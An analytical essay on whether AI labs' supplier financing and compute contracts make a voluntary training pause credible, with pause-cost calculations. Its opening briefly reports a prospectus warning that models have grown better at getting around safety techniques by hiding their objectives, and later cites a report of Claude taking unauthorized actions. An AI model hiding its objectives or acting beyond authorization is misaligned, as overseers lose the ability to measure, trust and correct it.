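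Anthropic also tells investors about risks that might make someone want it to stop. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well they behave.

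Anthropic presents slowing down mainly as something regulation or industry-wide standards might bring about. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the rules it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". In a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business.

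Mowshowitz says the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If so, a long training pause would threaten that plan as well as the next product.

Anthropic says that to pay its computing bills it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", according to Kahn, although it expects its growth rate to decline. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, about 4% of the $269 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft disclosed in the same prospectus. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Those contracts would make a pause easier to survive, because customers who preferred a rival's newer model would still owe Anthropic money.

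### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30, five weeks after the company filed the prospectus and 11 days after its shares began trading. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The delay was meant to give staff time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

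| Step | Length | Kind of pause |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Training |
| Hold back general release of new frontier models | Until filters against misuse improve | Release |
| Keep each new frontier model out of research on stronger models | First 14 days after training | Slows research, stops nothing |

Parekh lists these steps and notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. They don't include buying less computing, and no one has reported that Google, Amazon or Microsoft lost orders as a result. The episode therefore tests Anthropic's willingness to wait more than its suppliers'.

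Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it paused the release of its next AI model, having dipped below their $83 listing price the week before. Nolan (2026) reported the rise in the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The morning's rise suggests that shareholders didn't expect the delay to cost much revenue, but they may have thought six weeks was too short to matter.

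Several critics thought Anthropic's 14-day waiting period was too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from the dangerous ones. The waiting periods would then add 12 weeks in total. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei answers that six weeks is a lot when the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

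Anthropic has not offered the kind of stop Lifland wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so an outsider could not show that they had broken it.

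### Pause conditions in the safety frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards for increasingly capable models and said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outpaced the safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the pause commitment, according to the June 2026 essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic replaced it with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

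The first version also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Later revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, power to demand an outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Those powers concern models Anthropic has already built. They don't let the Trust forbid the next training run, though the directors it elects could.

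In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI found that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and the company introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same week, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Astra was on the market by the autumn, and Mowshowitz cites its quality as one reason for Anthropic's slower growth. A lab that holds back a model can therefore expect to lose business quickly if its rival doesn't do the same.

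OpenAI also has a much narrower automatic rule. Its monitoring tools are meant to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying model activity and pause that activity if the staff can't resolve the alert in time, according to Fortune (2026). Both labs paused some training or releases in 2026, "but neither is stopping" (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

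The known triggers are all technical, such as a dangerous capability or an unresolved alert. No public account of either framework seems to describe a clause on financing or computing contracts. Such a clause would be useful because a lab that planned to obey its own pause rule could negotiate a right to postpone deliveries whenever the rule applied. A lab without that right could follow its framework fully and still owe its suppliers the full minimum.

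### What the suppliers say the money is for

AMD and Nvidia say fairly openly in their filings that they expect business in return for their support. The cloud companies have talked more about partnership. When Microsoft announced its larger investment in OpenAI in January 2023, it spoke of advancing AI research and said it would build more supercomputers for OpenAI. In February, Google Cloud announced that it would build large clusters of chips for Anthropic to use. When Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic that September, it highlighted Anthropic's plan to train models on Amazon's own chips. Each investor described the lab as both a research partner and a buyer of computing.

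None of the five appears to have said publicly what it would do if a lab paused. The closest evidence is how their leaders responded to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that called for the whole industry to slow down. Parekh reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI lab, backed the call within hours, along with Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Microsoft and Google earn money from computing in many ways, and Google would also gain time if a rival lab slowed down. Nvidia depends much more directly on new chip orders. The split is consistent with those interests, but Huang has also long disagreed with Amodei about China and open models, so it isn't clear how much chip orders influenced his response.

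Nadella and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace of development but did not offer to waive anyone's minimum payments. Amodei had not asked them to, and he wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers, helped bring about the suspension of two Anthropic models, although perhaps not on purpose. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive took a report to the White House about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. At least six companies raised the matter with senior officials within a day. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the two models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide.

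Amazon was Anthropic's largest outside shareholder and had a great deal to lose if Anthropic's sales fell, but it went to the government anyway. So suppliers don't always put their financial interest in a lab's growth first, especially when the lab's product might harm their reputation or their other customers. The episode is still poor evidence about a voluntary pause, because the government ordered the suspension and it covered models Anthropic had already released. Anthropic was selling Fable again by the autumn.

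### The legal obstacle to a joint pause

Both labs' rules take competitors' actions into account, and Anthropic has argued since the summer that slowing down works best when everyone does it. In June it published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI already speeds up its own development. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, Anthropic reasoned that a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The report therefore proposed a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify each other's compliance. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) pointed out that the report came out days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares.

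US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Each lab may decide on its own to slow down, but agreeing to do so together is much riskier. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement. Similar public statements by four executives probably aren't enough, since executives can support an essay's argument without committing to do anything.

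In the essay, Amodei had called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

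A waiver for safety talks might not cover the supplier deals. Labs could use it to compare test results or agree on safeguards, and perhaps to set a common waiting period before training. But an agreement to buy fewer chips would directly reduce the sales of Nvidia and AMD, which might sue, and a court would see it as much more like an ordinary buyers' cartel.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme that would face the same problem. A lab would pause certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would be notified and pause related work too. In the simplest version, participation is voluntary and public pressure enforces the pauses. But a plaintiff could cite the notice and the matching pauses as evidence of an agreement, even if no lab had signed one.

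The circular deals slightly increase the antitrust risk of a pause. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If both labs asked Microsoft in the same month to postpone deliveries, a plaintiff could argue that they were coordinating through a shared investor.

A lab can safely offer to slow down if its rivals do, because the legal risk of making such an agreement means it may never have to keep the promise. Amodei's proposal to put the limits into legislation would remove that excuse. Legislation would also spare a lab from paying its suppliers during a pause, if their contracts excuse it from payment when the government orders it to stop.

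### Whether the deals make a promise to pause less believable

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes the fullest published case that these financial ties discourage labs from pausing. A lab that has promised fixed payments to cloud companies risks a dispute with them if it pauses its growth, and those companies are among its largest investors. The essay describes the contracts as "written around the brake never being pulled". Investors have also bought shares at a price based on rapid growth. PitchBook, a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The essay argues that a lab's leaders know all this in advance, so they will avoid making a binding promise to pause, or find a reason to drop it.

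The essay's main evidence is timing. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it adopted the 2023 policy and $380 billion in the month it removed the pause commitment, and it had loosened the policy in between. SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the 2024 revision and to 1.7 a year later, while investors kept paying more for the shares.

This is suggestive, but competition was growing over the same years, and Kaplan blamed competitors for the change. GovAI, which published *Coordinated Pausing*, largely accepted that explanation. A lab that owed its suppliers nothing might have dropped the promise too. The essay shows that the commitment weakened as the money grew and gives a plausible reason the money would matter, but it can't show how much of the weakening the supplier deals caused.

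*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion from Anthropic's past conduct. It claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the company later released models that did, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The post doubts that Anthropic's governance and investment structures would hold up under real pressure and advises employees to treat the company as an ordinary frontier lab.

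Unusually, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* named three findings that would prove it wrong.

1. A public charter that kept the Trust's board majority and explicitly reserved the authority to halt development.
2. A new scaling policy with triggers that a stranger could check.
3. Anthropic delaying or stopping "something material" after its shares were trading, and telling shareholders why.

The prospectus satisfied half of the first, since the Trust still elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he regards as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. The November delay looks like the third, the strongest according to the essay. It is debatable whether six weeks is material, but this was a real training delay at a listed company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, and in June the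 essay's author plainly didn't expect one.

### Votes, cash and spare computing

The essay's concern is that a lab would still have to pay its bills during a pause, whatever voting rights its backers hold. The simplest reply to the credibility argument, that backers have few votes, doesn't address this concern, because the essay never claimed that Amazon would vote down a pause.

The reply about cash is much stronger. The essay described "a balance sheet with no slack" in June. By October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. The listing and the private placement then brought in roughly $118 billion. Added to the cash on hand, that makes about $249 billion, before subtracting fees and what the company has spent since. Even with no revenue, this would cover more than two years of the commitments falling due up to 2030, which average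 $105 billion a year.

So Anthropic could afford a pause of some months if its leaders wanted one. They may not, because shareholders invested to fund growth. The same argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose customers covered only about a third of its costs in 2025. Parekh reported in October that OpenAI's own listing was now expected next year. OpenAI therefore needs its plans to appeal to new investors.

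The third reply is that a pause in training needn't leave the machines idle, since the lab can use them to serve customers or do safety research. Anthropic's steps in November offer some support for this. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment and security work, and its safety researchers, but not its other researchers, may use the new model during the 14-day wait.

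During a pause, safety research and customer demand could use only a limited amount of the freed computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion in direct costs of serving customers, according to Kahn. Research therefore accounted for about 80% of the combined total, and some of it was already on safety. For a few weeks, extra safety experiments and a backlog of customer requests could probably fill much of the gap. Over a year, Anthropic would need either several times as much demand from paying customers or safety research on a scale no lab has yet attempted, and its computing capacity would keep growing.

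### Why these statements predict so little

A prospectus lists things that might go wrong for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the filing presents harms to the public as possible costs to Anthropic. If Anthropic warns that its views on safety may slow its growth, shareholders will find it harder to sue after a pause, and nobody can sue over the warning if the company never pauses. Because the warning is useful to Anthropic either way, it gives little indication of whether the company will pause.

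Companies also have to please recruits, lawmakers and regulators. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, which gives the company a reason to talk about restraint even to readers who will never buy its shares. A lab that asks lawmakers for rules may hope to shape them. Lansing cites a Politico report that Anthropic was quietly promoting a bill that would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A cloud company that owns part of a lab has good reason to tell competition regulators that the lab makes its own decisions, whether or not the cloud company would press for payment during a pause.

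Expectations about whether Anthropic would pause or slow down have been wrong in both directions. Its 2023 policy included a pause commitment that was gone by February 2026. In October, Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggested that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but within weeks it did slow down alone.

The suppliers' silence is even harder to interpret, because a supplier would have good reason to say nothing until a lab asked, whether or not it was willing to waive minimum payments. If Google announced that it would waive them for a lab that paused over safety, other customers would soon claim safety concerns to avoid paying too. Announcing that it would insist on full payment would make it look as though it were punishing caution.

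## Calculating what a pause would cost a lab

The published contracts contain enough figures for a rough estimate of what a year's pause would cost a lab like Anthropic or OpenAI, though the biggest item, lost sales, remains a guess. The estimate compares a lab that pauses for 12 months with an otherwise identical lab that doesn't, and counts only the differences.

### The formula

C = L + G + (M − U) + K

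- C is the cost of the pause to the lab.
- L is the profit lost because new models arrive late, after subtracting the cost of the computing that would have trained and served them.
- G is the value of share grants and investment tranches that the lab loses or receives late.
- M is what the lab still has to pay for computing that the pause leaves idle.
- U is what the idle computing earns in other uses.
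- K is the extra cost of raising money later.

M is easy to misread because the pause doesn't cause payments that the lab would owe anyway. Suppose a lab would have made a sale of 10 using 4 of computing, for a profit of 6. If it loses the sale but can cancel the computing, it is 6 worse off. If it still has to pay for the computing, it is 10 worse off, or 7 if it can rent the machines out for 3. The computing costs 4 in each case, and the loss varies only with whether the lab can cancel it or find another use for the machines.

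The same thing shows up in the algebra. Let S be the sales lost, B the computing bill behind those sales, and A the part of that bill the lab can escape. Then L = S − B and M = B − A, and when both go into the formula, B cancels:

C = S − A − U + G + K

So the size of the bill cancels out of the calculation. Anthropic's $276.2 billion of minimum payments to three cloud companies adds to the cost of a pause only by keeping A small. Separately, the bill can still bankrupt a lab that runs short of cash.

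Warrants and tranches that the lab hasn't yet earned count toward the cost of a pause, because the supplier hands them over only if the lab carries on. A warrant to buy shares at one cent each counts at nearly the shares' full value. A $10 billion tranche counts for much less than $10 billion, because a lab that loses it keeps the shares it would have given in return. The lab loses only the difference between the supplier's terms and the next investor's.

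A fall in the lab's own share price doesn't belong in the sum. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the listing price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so a 10% fall would reduce its market value by $150 billion. That drop would be the market's estimate of the same lost profits over many more years, so adding it would count them twice. A lower share price costs the company money only if it has to sell new shares at that price, and that cost is part of K.

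### An invented lab

Every figure in the middle column is an assumption. The right-hand column shows the real figure it imitates.

| | Assumed | Nearest real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sales without a pause | $100 billion in year one, $150 billion in year two | Projections of $81.7 billion and $193.6 billion for Anthropic's next four quarters |
| Computing bill in year one | $70 billion | $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments due in the year to September 2027 |
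| Part of the bill the lab can cancel on 90 days' notice | $25 billion a year | Anthropic's SpaceXAI contracts, about $37 billion a year |
| Cost of replacing cancelled computing afterwards | $4 billion | An estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion for leaving SpaceX in a hurry |
| Computing that trains stronger models | $35 billion | At least 73% of one lab's computing spending is outside paying customers |
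| Earnings from spare computing | 60 cents per dollar of its cost | None |
| One new gigawatt | Costs $12 billion a year and brings in $20 billion of sales | Anthropic's 58 cents of computing per dollar of revenue |
| Warrant | $12 billion of a chipmaker's shares per gigawatt, one gigawatt a year | AMD's warrant for OpenAI |
| Supplier's next investment | $10 billion, costing $1 billion more from anyone else | Google's and Amazon's conditional money for Anthropic |
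| Later borrowing | $40 billion for a year, at 13% after a pause instead of 9% | The two rates on Broadcom's notes |
| Wages and other costs | $20 billion a year | About $23 billion at Anthropic, without non-cash donation charges |

The sales projections, the 12-month bill and the 58 cents come from Cape Fear Advisors, and the cost of leaving SpaceX from PitchBook (2026).

Gan (2026) calculated the 73% in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* from one lab's 2026 accounts, apparently Anthropic's. It is safer to use than the 80% implied by the figures Kahn reported. Kahn's figures include $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half of the year, but Zinner puts all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at 55% of revenue, which is only $9.0 billion. The 73% also covers safety research and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the hypothetical lab spends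 half its computing bill on training stronger models, the same share as in Gan's model.

The 60-cent figure is the least certain number in the table. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has usually exceeded supply, which suggests that spare machines could earn back their full cost. But Gan notes that in the same filing, Anthropic warns it might be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

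Lost sales need assumptions of their own.

| Sales, in billions of dollars | No pause | Training pause | Release pause | Purchase pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 95 | 70 | 100 |
| Year two | 150 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| Lost over two years | | 35 | 50 | 20 |

In the training pause, the lab still releases the models it has finished, so it loses little until rivals are a generation ahead. In the release pause, sales stay at roughly the rate Anthropic had reached by autumn 2026, then recover when the lab releases everything it trained during the pause. In the purchase pause, the lab takes delivery of the machines it has already ordered but orders no more, so it is one gigawatt short in year two.

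### Three pauses of twelve months

| Billions of dollars, rounded | Training | Release | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost (S) | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| Payments escaped (A) | −15 | 0 | −12 |
| Earned by spare computing (U) | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppliers' rewards lost (G) | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Dearer capital (K) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the pause (C) | 12 | 53 | 23 |

The training pause costs the least because it frees $35 billion of computing. The lab gives notice on its flexible contract, pays for three more months and saves about $19 billion, minus the $4 billion it will cost to replace the capacity. It uses the other $16 billion of computing for other work, recovering 60 cents of value per dollar.

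In year one, the pausing lab has about $34 billion left after its costs, compared with $10 billion if it had carried on. The financial damage comes in year two, so the lab's accounts would look best during the pause, and an outsider could not tell from them what the pause would cost.

Year two might also go better than assumed. Computing keeps growing under contracts the lab signed earlier, so a lab that slows down has more machines when it speeds up again. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its computing, and finds that it takes 22 months to make progress that would otherwise have taken 18. This section's invented lab gives up some of this advantage by cancelling a contract.

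Lost sales make up nearly all the cost of the release pause. The lab keeps training, so it still needs all its machines and can't avoid any payments. The assumption that sales stay level may be too optimistic, since about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn reports that many can leave with little or no notice. If year-one sales fell to $55 billion, the cost would be $68 billion.

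The circular deals account for most of the cost only in the purchase pause. The lab would lose $13 billion from the warrant and the tranche, while the missing gigawatt would have earned $8 billion more than it cost. Without the supplier rewards, the purchase pause would cost $10 billion instead of $23 billion. If the chipmaker extended its deadline so that the lab could earn the shares a year later, the cost would fall to about $11 billion, plus any loss from the delay.

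### Cash and the right to leave

A lab's cash reserves barely change the cost of a pause, but they determine whether the lab can survive until the pause ends. In the release pause, the lab takes in $70 billion in year one and spends $90 billion, leaving a shortfall of $20 billion. With $10 billion in reserve and no new investment, it runs out of cash in six months and has to ask its suppliers for help, much as Winstar had to ask Lucent. The figure of 2 for more expensive capital would then be far too low, because a missed payment can make years of rent due at once. A lab with $100 billion could easily cover the shortfall, and the $91.6 billion that Anthropic raised from the public would cover it for more than four years at the same rate.

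The right to leave matters more to the total, and the best real example is Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. In a May 2026 filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the headline total. In June, SpaceX cited the short notice period to explain to the SEC why it hadn't filed the contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). By October the maximum had grown to $120.5 billion.

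If Anthropic left as early as the October terms allow, it would pay at most about $19 billion from December to May, or 15% of that maximum.

How much such a clause saves depends on what the lab could otherwise do with the machines.

| Training pause by the invented lab alone | Cost |
|---|---|
| As assumed | $12 billion |
| The lab can't cancel any contract | $16 billion |
| Spare computing earns 20 cents on the dollar | $19 billion |
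| Spare computing earns nothing | $22 billion |
| No cancellation, and spare computing earns 20 cents | $30 billion |

The clause is worth $4 billion when other companies are eager to rent and $11 billion when they aren't. But flexibility costs money every year, whether or not the lab pauses. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it cost "significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At a 25% premium, the invented lab would pay an extra $5 billion a year for its flexible contract. No lab would pay that just to keep the option of pausing unless it thought a pause quite likely. Anthropic paid more because it needed the machines at once.

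The clause has two other drawbacks for a lab that pauses over safety. SpaceX, which PitchBook notes is a direct competitor, can use it too. And if Anthropic hands the machines back, SpaceX can train on them. SpaceX said in its filing that it was already training its Grok 5 model in one of the data centers where it rents capacity to Anthropic. So the step that saves a pausing lab the most money may do little to slow AI development overall.

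### If every lab paused

Most of the sales lost in a solo pause go to rivals. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this with a standard formula for market shares. If all labs charge the same price, lab i's share is

share of i = qᵢ^θ ÷ (q₁^θ + q₂^θ + … + qₙ^θ)

where q is the quality of each lab's model, n is the number of labs, and θ measures how much customers care about quality. Take three equal labs and set θ to 1. If two of them double their quality while the third stands still, the third lab's share falls from 33% to 20%. If all three stand still, the shares don't move. Total demand may still grow more slowly than it would have with better models, so a shared pause isn't free.

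The next table assumes that a shared pause cuts lost sales to $10 billion for a training pause, $20 billion for a release pause and $12 billion for a purchase pause. It also assumes spare computing earns only 20 cents on the dollar, because every lab has some to rent out. In the purchase pause, the chipmaker's shares fall by a quarter, which cuts $9 billion from the $36 billion value of the warrant shares the lab could still earn.

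| Cost in billions of dollars | One lab pauses | All labs pause |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | 12 | −6 |
| Release pause | 53 | 23 |
| Purchase pause | 23 | 24 |

On these guesses, the labs would gain financially from a joint training pause, because each would save more on computing than it lost in sales. Much of that saving would come out of the suppliers' revenue. A joint purchase pause would be no cheaper for a lab than a solo one, because its losses on the chipmaker's shares would cancel out the benefit of keeping its customers.

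Gan also finds that rivalry matters most, using a model without supplier deals. Three racing labs get through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a rule binding all of them would extend it to 69 months. Each lab races partly because it bears only a share of the risk its speed creates, and partly to win the market. Removing the contest for the market first eliminates over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the baseline danger is lower. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan adds that the White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

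That is weaker evidence than it looks that competition, and not supplier money, drives the pace. Gan assumes how fast the labs race and then sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces that speed. Competition therefore accounts for whatever impatience and shared risk can't explain. If warrants and tranches also push labs to go faster, Gan's figure for competition includes their effect.

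### The supplier's sum

New Street Research estimated that each $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring $35 billion of sales. At the 75% margin cited by Axios, those sales would yield about $26 billion of gross profit. Nvidia would still be about $16 billion ahead if its OpenAI shares became worthless, so a supplier can rationally fund a customer it expects to fail. But this calculation assumes that Nvidia wouldn't have made those sales without the investment.

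| If the shares become worthless (billions of dollars) | Extra gross profit | Supplier's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| All $35 billion of sales are extra | 26 | +16 |
| Half the sales are extra | 13 | +3 |
| 38% of the sales are extra | 10 | 0 |
| None are extra, because chips are scarce | 0 | −10 |
| The lab stops after buying $10 billion of chips | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| A cloud company with a 40% margin, all sales extra | 14 | +4 |

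The supplier also loses more if it has already made the chips. If the lab stopped after buying $10 billion's worth and nobody wanted the rest, the supplier would be left with another $6 billion or so of unsold stock.

A cloud company has much less room for error than a chipmaker. At a 40% margin, it can lose its whole investment in the lab and still break even only if at least 71% of its sales to the lab would not have happened without the investment.

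Investing could still pay while chips are scarce if it protected the supplier's prices. Activant Capital, an investment firm, argues that Nvidia funds smaller cloud companies to increase competition among its buyers, because it couldn't sustain gross margins above 70% if it depended on a few giant buyers. At the latest quarterly pace of sales, one percentage point of margin is worth about $4.6 billion a year to Nvidia. A $10 billion investment that protected one point would pay for itself in a little over two years, even if Nvidia sold no extra chips.

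The same arithmetic suggests that a supplier might raise its offer to talk a lab out of pausing its purchases, which no contract clause would show in advance. A gigawatt of chips adds about $26 billion to Nvidia's gross profit if nobody else would have bought them. The hypothetical lab's reward for buying a gigawatt is $12 billion, so a chipmaker with Nvidia's margins could double the reward and still make money.

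### Why suppliers lend, and why promises get harder to keep

The standard reference on vendor financing is *Trade Credit* by Petersen and Rajan (1997). Using data on small American firms, they found that firms rely on their suppliers for credit when banks won't lend, and that suppliers with good access to credit offer more of it. Suppliers know their customers' business, can resell the goods if a customer fails, and profit if the customer survives, which Petersen and Rajan call an implicit equity stake. High margins also help, since a supplier that earns 75 cents on each extra dollar of sales can tolerate a lot of bad debt.

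Most of this fits the AI deals, although the supplier's stake in the lab is now explicit. A supplier can resell the chips only while other labs want them, so reselling would fail if the labs paused purchases jointly. The implicit stake gives a lab some hope of being granted more time. If the supplier values money a year from now at 10% less, postponing a gigawatt by a year costs it about $2.6 billion of its $26 billion gross profit, while losing the customer costs it all of that profit and every later order. A supplier that believed the pause was temporary should therefore agree to wait, but it might well not believe that. A lab with a ten-year contract also differs a good deal from small firms buying ordinary goods on a few weeks' credit.

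Kydland and Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why sensible promises get broken. A plan can be the best one when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, and people who foresee this won't believe the announcement. A lab that promises to pause if its models become dangerous has the same problem, even if it takes no money from suppliers. The promise costs nothing to make, but keeping it costs more every year as sales grow, and the models that would trigger a pause are likely to be the ones customers most want.

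*The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1980) showed that a company can build capacity early to convince rivals that it will produce a lot, because once it has paid for the factory, each further unit costs only labor and materials. The minimum payments in a take-or-pay contract have the same effect on a lab. After signing, another month of training on the contracted machines costs almost nothing extra, so the lab will train even when the benefit is small. Rivals who know about the contract can expect this and have less reason to slow down themselves. This is the best theoretical argument that the deals make pausing less likely. It depends on the low added cost of using the machines, not on the rent owed, so it wouldn't apply to a lab that could rent them out at full price.

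Recent papers cover parts of this problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) catalogs loops between companies, such as Nvidia's investment in xAI, whose training system ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Matsuoka treats circular financing as one way a slump would spread, and gives a 25% probability to a crash in which AI becomes a cheap commodity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's other papers, examines two promises a regulator might make about pacing: a cap on risk and a limit on delay. Grogan describes, without a formal model, how an investor in a lab can profit from the lab's computing bill. None of them models a supplier that both owns part of a lab and sells it computing while the lab decides whether to stop.

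### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation for the invented lab leaves out staff who might quit or join because of a pause, regulators, and the possibility that the lab reconsiders after 12 months. The two-year window also assumes that the lab eventually catches up. If it permanently lost its place among the leaders because of the pause, the loss could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

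The calculation also omits the benefit of pausing. If an accident would destroy a lab worth $1.5 trillion, the training pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of that accident by 0.8 percentage points, the purchase pause by 1.5 points and the release pause by 3.5. These thresholds count only the shareholders' money. A board that also gave weight to everyone else's interests, as Anthropic's must, would pause for a smaller reduction in risk.

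Of the unpublished contract terms that could change these totals, a right to postpone deliveries during a pause would matter most. If the invented lab could put off all $35 billion of its training computing and use it later in place of new orders, a solo training pause would cost about $2 billion instead of $12 billion. A ban on renting out or reusing spare machines would raise the cost to $22 billion. In a purchase pause, a warrant that paid double for the gigawatt the lab skipped would add $12 billion.

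The redacted conditions on funding from Google and Amazon matter less, because missing one would cost the hypothetical lab only $1 billion if it can raise the money elsewhere, as assumed here. Any right to postpone deliveries or rent out machines would be in the unpublished cloud hosting agreements.
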